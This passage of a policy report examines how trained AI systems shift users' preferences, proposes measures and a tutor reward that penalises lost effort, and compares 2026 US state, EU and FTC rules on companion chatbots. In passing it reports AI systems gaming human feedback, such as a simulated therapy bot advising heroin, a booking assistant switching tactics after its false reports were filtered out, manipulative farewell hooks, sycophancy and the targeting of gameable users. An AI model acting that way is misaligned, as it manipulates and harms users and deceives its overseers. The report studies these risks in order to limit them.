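Developers can also limit a system's influence during training by shortening the horizon over which it plans. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, *D* from users' initial preferences was 3.7 for the short-sighted recommender and 7.6 for the long-term one, so the short horizon roughly halved the shift. But a short horizon can make clickbait more attractive, as the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows. The penalised recommenders also did better with the long horizon, probably because planning ahead helped them avoid shifts as well as cause them.

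A team can also train on expert judgements or later outcomes instead of clicks, ratings and replies from users' sessions. This goes further than filtering out the worst conversations, a method that partly failed in the experiments with simulated therapy users. Facebook took a step in this direction in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to decide which political posts to promote.

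Giving up such signals can reduce use, and it doesn't always improve what people see. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The chronological feeds also contained a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, up by 70% on Facebook, partly because the ordinary ranking included rules about quality. The ban must also cover release decisions. If a company trains a tutor on expert judgements but uses A/B tests to release whichever version gets the most stars, user ratings will still shape the tutor.

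### Checks for a director, a tutor and a companion

| System | What to measure | Baseline | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game director | Regret about time and money after two weeks away, with separate results for heavy spenders and children | New players randomly given difficulty settings that they choose themselves | Play and spending rise, but more players say they wish they had stopped sooner |
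| Tutor | An unaided test weeks later, and how often students skip suitably hard problems | Students randomly given the same syllabus in an order set by teachers | Ratings rise while test scores fall, or scores hold up but students avoid effort |
| Companion app | Loneliness, sleep and time with other people after a week without the app, with separate results for people who were lonely at the start | New users randomly given the same characters without training on engagement, and a group with no companion | Return visits rise while users see less of their friends or find it harder to stop |

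The companion should be compared with two baselines. Comparing it with the same characters without engagement training isolates the effect of that training, and comparing it with no companion shows whether the product helps at all. A break from the app could be hard on someone who already depends on it, so the company should ask for consent and let people return early.

### A penalty that spares learning

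Applying Carroll and colleagues' distance directly to a tutor's ratings would penalize good teaching. Suppose a student rates hard tasks 0.3 because they can't do them, and 0.7 after ten good lessons. Measured by the student's initial preferences, each later hard task is still worth only 0.3, so *D* grows by 0.4 per session. The hypothetical tutor that taught its student to prefer easy work added 0.6 per session, and the formula has no term that distinguishes the two cases.

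Farquhar and colleagues' news experiment suggests a way round this. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the recommender influence loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. A tutor's designers could likewise protect willingness to make an effort while leaving the tutor free to change what students know. One possible reward is

gain on a later unaided test − λ × max(0, *q*₀ − *q*),

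where *q* is the share of suitably hard problems that students attempt without asking for the answer, *q*₀ is the same share in the comparison group, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If students attempt 80% of these problems and the comparison group attempts 89%, as in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, the penalty is 0.09λ. If students become more willing to try than the comparison group, there is no penalty.

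The definition of "suitably hard" has to depend on the student. Everyone in Liu and colleagues' experiments faced the same final problems, so some people may have skipped them because they lacked the skill. The designers could give each student problems that the student has about a 60% chance of solving. They should estimate that chance from a separate test, since a tutor can inflate its own estimate by setting easy exercises. A tutor trained on this reward might still keep *q* high by nagging students until they try. To detect this, the designers could keep some measures out of training, such as which problems students choose without prompting.

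## Laws and outside scrutiny

A company that protects its users from unwanted influence may lose engagement to a competitor that doesn't, and users can't easily tell the two apart. A law could remove that disadvantage by applying to both companies.

Most of the new rules restrict what a system shows or writes to people. A rule could also restrict the training objective, or reward, or require its disclosure. Outputs are easier to regulate because anyone with an account can collect them. But if a law bans one way of prolonging a conversation and leaves the reward unchanged, training will favour the next best way. The simulated booking assistant switched tactics this way when researchers filtered out its false reports.

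### Twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to software, and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and attempts to maximise engagement, such as offering points.

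Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Five cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Connecticut's law also prohibits a company from offering minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

### Washington's list of techniques

Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. If a company knows that a user is under 18, or directs its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight:

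- prompting the user to come back for comfort or company;
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic partner;
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account;
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or total reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults;
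- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship.

The fourth item fits several of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues collected, such as "You're leaving already?" It doesn't clearly fit "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", which expresses no distress and kept people longest. The list isn't exhaustive, and a lawyer could argue that this hook discourages breaks, but the item on breaks covers only statements "designed to" discourage them. If the hook scored well with a reward model because conversations tend to continue after it, the company could argue that nobody designed it. A court might reply that the company designed it by choosing that reward.

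Adults get much less protection, mainly the same crisis procedures and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. The law firm Hunton's summary, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), notes that both private citizens and the attorney general can sue, which is unusual for a law of this kind. Private suits could reveal more than the statute requires companies to disclose, because US courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, including ones about how it trained and selected a chatbot.

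The law excludes a chatbot inside a video game if it can discuss only the game. The version the House first passed also excluded chatbots used specifically for education. Hunton says the final law's exclusion covers "narrowly tailored educational tools", so an AI tutor that also chats about a pupil's weekend may not qualify.

### New York's twelve features

On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which is much stricter than the state's existing AI companion law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if the system doesn't act like a friend or sustain a relationship.

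The law exempts customer-service tools, tools for a business's internal use, and tools that only improve efficiency or help with research or technical problems. The customer-service and assistance tools must also be unable to respond on other topics. No exemption mentions education or games. Language-model tutors and game masters both give ongoing, adaptive responses, so both appear to be covered. A tutor's makers could claim that it provides research assistance, but the exemption would require that to be its only purpose.

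The table lists the twelve features that companies are not allowed to offer to minors, with invented examples of how a tutor or game master might break each rule.

| Barred feature | Possible violation |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is a human, living or feeling character, real or fictional | A game master speaks as an innkeeper |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | A tutor calls itself the pupil's teacher |
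| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | A tutor tells a pupil that it loved their essay |
| Flattery or sycophancy | A tutor calls a weak answer brilliant |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | A tutor asks whether the pupil is frustrated |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | A tutor remembers that a pupil has dyslexia |
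| Deceiving minors about its being a machine without feelings | A ghost in a game insists that it is really afraid |
| Other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Depends on the regulations |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or the misuse of drugs or alcohol | A character in a story recommends a drinking contest |
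| Encouraging secrecy about the chatbot, isolation or avoiding help from adults | A wizard swears the player to silence about their talks |
| Optimising engagement in a way that overrides the safety guardrails | A game master ignores its own time limit to finish a scene |
| Sexually explicit material | A game master describes a sex scene |

Read literally, the first of these rules would make it very hard to run a language-model version of *Dungeons & Dragons* for teenagers, and the fifth would bar some of the emotional support that Chang and colleagues rewarded in their mathematics tutor. Courts may read some of the rules more narrowly.

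The law restricts a tutor that says "I'm proud of you", but it does not cover a program that only picks exercises, because that program generates no language. The imaginary tutor that makes its pupils prefer easy work would therefore be legal, and so would a difficulty optimiser like EA's.

Only the eleventh item mentions engagement, and it applies only when pursuing engagement overrides the chatbot's guardrails. A company could still train a chatbot to prolong conversations, as Chai did, if the replies stayed within those guardrails and complied with the other eleven items. The ban on old personal information would do more to limit targeting. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out gameable users mostly from notes about them, and a companion in New York could not use such notes with minors.

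The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of money and profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Whether a model can be destroyed under this last remedy depends on how its training data was obtained, not on what the company rewarded during training.

### California's risk assessments and audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law's text.

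From July 1, 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. The assessment must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. The company must also describe its methods, take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, and document them.

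The law also bars some of the same outputs as Washington's and New York's laws, including excessive praise and discouraging users from taking breaks. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a companion for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, and notifications and most long-term memory are off. These limits weaken the incentive to influence users, though they don't refer to it. If a company rewards long sessions, a child's session adds no reward after the first hour.

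Another clause could affect training directly. It lets companies use a child's personal information only as far as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child asked for, to protect safety and security, or to meet legal duties. Training a reward model on children's conversations to increase retention is hard to describe as necessary for any of these purposes. A company might argue that improving a product is part of maintaining it, or remove the identifying details and claim that the data is no longer personal.

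Large companies must have an independent auditor check their compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that. They also need an audit before releasing a substantial change that increases the risk to children. The auditor examines:

- the company's policies for meeting each requirement, and whether it follows them;
- the steps it took to reduce harm, and the tests it ran to see whether they work;
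- its internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible;
- any significant departures from the law, and the reasons for them.

The auditor can see all documents reasonably necessary for this work. These might include records of the reward, but the law doesn't require the auditor to examine what the company trains the chatbot to maximise. A company with good procedures could pass even if the reward were based purely on return visits.

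The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general also gets a summary and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters (2026) tracks, would have sent every full report to the attorney general and required an annual public report on the audits. Companies with revenue under $500 million, including start-ups whose apps children use heavily, are exempt from audits until 2032. A separate law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the broadcaster KION.

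SB 1119 takes its definition of a companion chatbot from California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. A tutor that sticks to algebra probably doesn't qualify, but a friendly one that remembers its pupils might. Universities are exempt, however, when they provide a chatbot only for educational use.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems in general, including conversational ones. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit people's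 age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Both bans apply to a system that has this effect on behaviour, even if nobody intended it. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission takes the view that the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover manipulation a system learned by gaming human feedback, though the word might seem to exclude techniques discovered in training. The simulated therapy chatbot did something close to this, and its advice to take heroin would easily meet the harm threshold.

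The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm, so it would not cover most cases in which software gradually changes people. A game may make a puzzle level easier without telling players, for example, and do them little harm. The Act's preamble recognises harm that builds up over time, which could help in a case against a companion app. But somebody would have to prove that the app caused the harm, and the company holds the data that could show this.

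The Act's list of high-risk systems also includes AI that schools and other educational institutions use to evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive tutor does this whenever it uses a student model to choose the next task. The high-risk category can therefore include a tutor that picks exercises without talking to the student, which New York's law does not cover, at least when a school uses the tutor. An app that someone studies with at home may fall outside the category.

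Developers of high-risk systems must keep technical documents that state what the system is designed to optimise for. If a system goes on learning after its release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. That risk is close to auto-induced distributional shift. But a developer could argue that pupils' growing taste for easy work isn't a bias, or that a tutor it retrains twice a year doesn't "go on learning". Only regulators, not the public, can ask for the documents, and developers of educational systems check their own compliance.

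These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027. Games and companion apps are not on the high-risk list as categories of their own. Developers of general-purpose language models already have to document what their models optimise for and show this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission could therefore ask how much weight a developer gives to thumbs-up ratings, although a small company that builds a companion on someone else's model would usually not have to keep this documentation.

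### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they measure and test for negative effects before and after release, and how they use personal information from conversations.

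A full answer to the first question could reveal that a company trains or selects its chatbot for retention, and an answer about testing could include evidence on how users change. No other US measure described here covers both subjects. But the orders apply only to these companies and don't require any new tests, and the answers aren't public.

The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can lead to a public report, but slowly. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions, and it published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companions would appear in mid-2029, long after the chatbots it described were out of date.

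### What the rules require companies to reveal

| Rule | Must the company state what it rewards? | Must it produce evidence of how users change? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's HB 2225 | No | No, only a yearly count of crisis referrals |
| New York's S9051B | No | No |
| California's SB 1119 | No | Partly, through evaluations of severe harm to children |
| EU bans on manipulation and exploitation | No | No |
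| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Yes, to regulators | Partly, through monitoring of the system's performance after release |
| FTC orders | Partly, to the FTC | Partly, if the company has already measured it |

None of these rules requires a company to compare its users with people who didn't use the product, or to follow them for long enough to detect a change in taste. California comes closest, but its assessment takes place before release and covers only severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". If a companion harms only the 2% of children who are unusually dependent on it, its maker could argue that a reasonable child would have been fine. The assessment also wouldn't cover a pupil who gradually stops attempting hard problems, because that isn't severe psychological harm.

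The EU's high-risk rules cover the training objective, but a document that states the objective may omit the A/B tests used to choose which version to release.

### Vague terms, age checks and speech

New York's law bans flattery without defining it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy, they had to decide in each case whether the user deserved agreement, and a company would have to make the same judgment in millions of conversations. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says it's unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered homework, reading and language-learning tools that pose none of the dangers of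 companions. Lawyers have raised similar concerns about Washington's law. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) warn that undefined terms are riskier for companies when private citizens can sue.

Supporters can point out that New York's attorney general may issue rules to clarify the terms, and that courts have long applied broad words such as "deceptive". A precise list would also be easier to evade, since training would lead products to whatever the list left out. Supporters also stress how many children already use these products. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly.

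These are good reasons for broad terms in a law about companions, but weaker reasons for applying the same terms to tutors, whose makers may remove harmless encouragement to be safe. Companies also had only two months between the signing and the start date.

A company has to find out which users are minors before it can treat them differently. New York's law lets a company offer the barred features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor, so adults must pass an age check or use the restricted version. Critics worry that age checks expose private information and end anonymous use. New York requires companies to delete the information immediately after the check, and to offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. California lets a company avoid checks by giving everyone the protections meant for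 children. Neither approach does much to protect a dependent adult who passes the check.

The US Constitution's protection of free speech may be the most serious obstacle to such laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto a separate bill on addictive social media features, arguing that it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". A similar argument could apply to New York's ban on chatbots that express opinions, because the ban restricts what children can read based on content.

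Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it that way at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's death. States can also argue that they are regulating a product's design, as they would a dangerous toy. That argument is stronger for California's time limits than for a ban on opinions.

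Required assessments can face the same objection. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't make online businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful content, because this forced the businesses to give opinions on a disputed question. SB 1119's assessments cover harm from using a product, which may be different enough to avoid the objection.

A law could require companies to list the signals they use to train a system and choose between versions, which are matters of fact rather than opinion. It would not need to define flattery or require age checks, and it would cover a system that only picks exercises as well as a companion that chats. Companies would probably object that their rewards are trade secrets, but they could give regulators the details in confidence and tell the public only the kinds of signal they use, such as ratings, return visits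 or later test scores. Chai and Meta have already published far more than that about how they train their chatbots.
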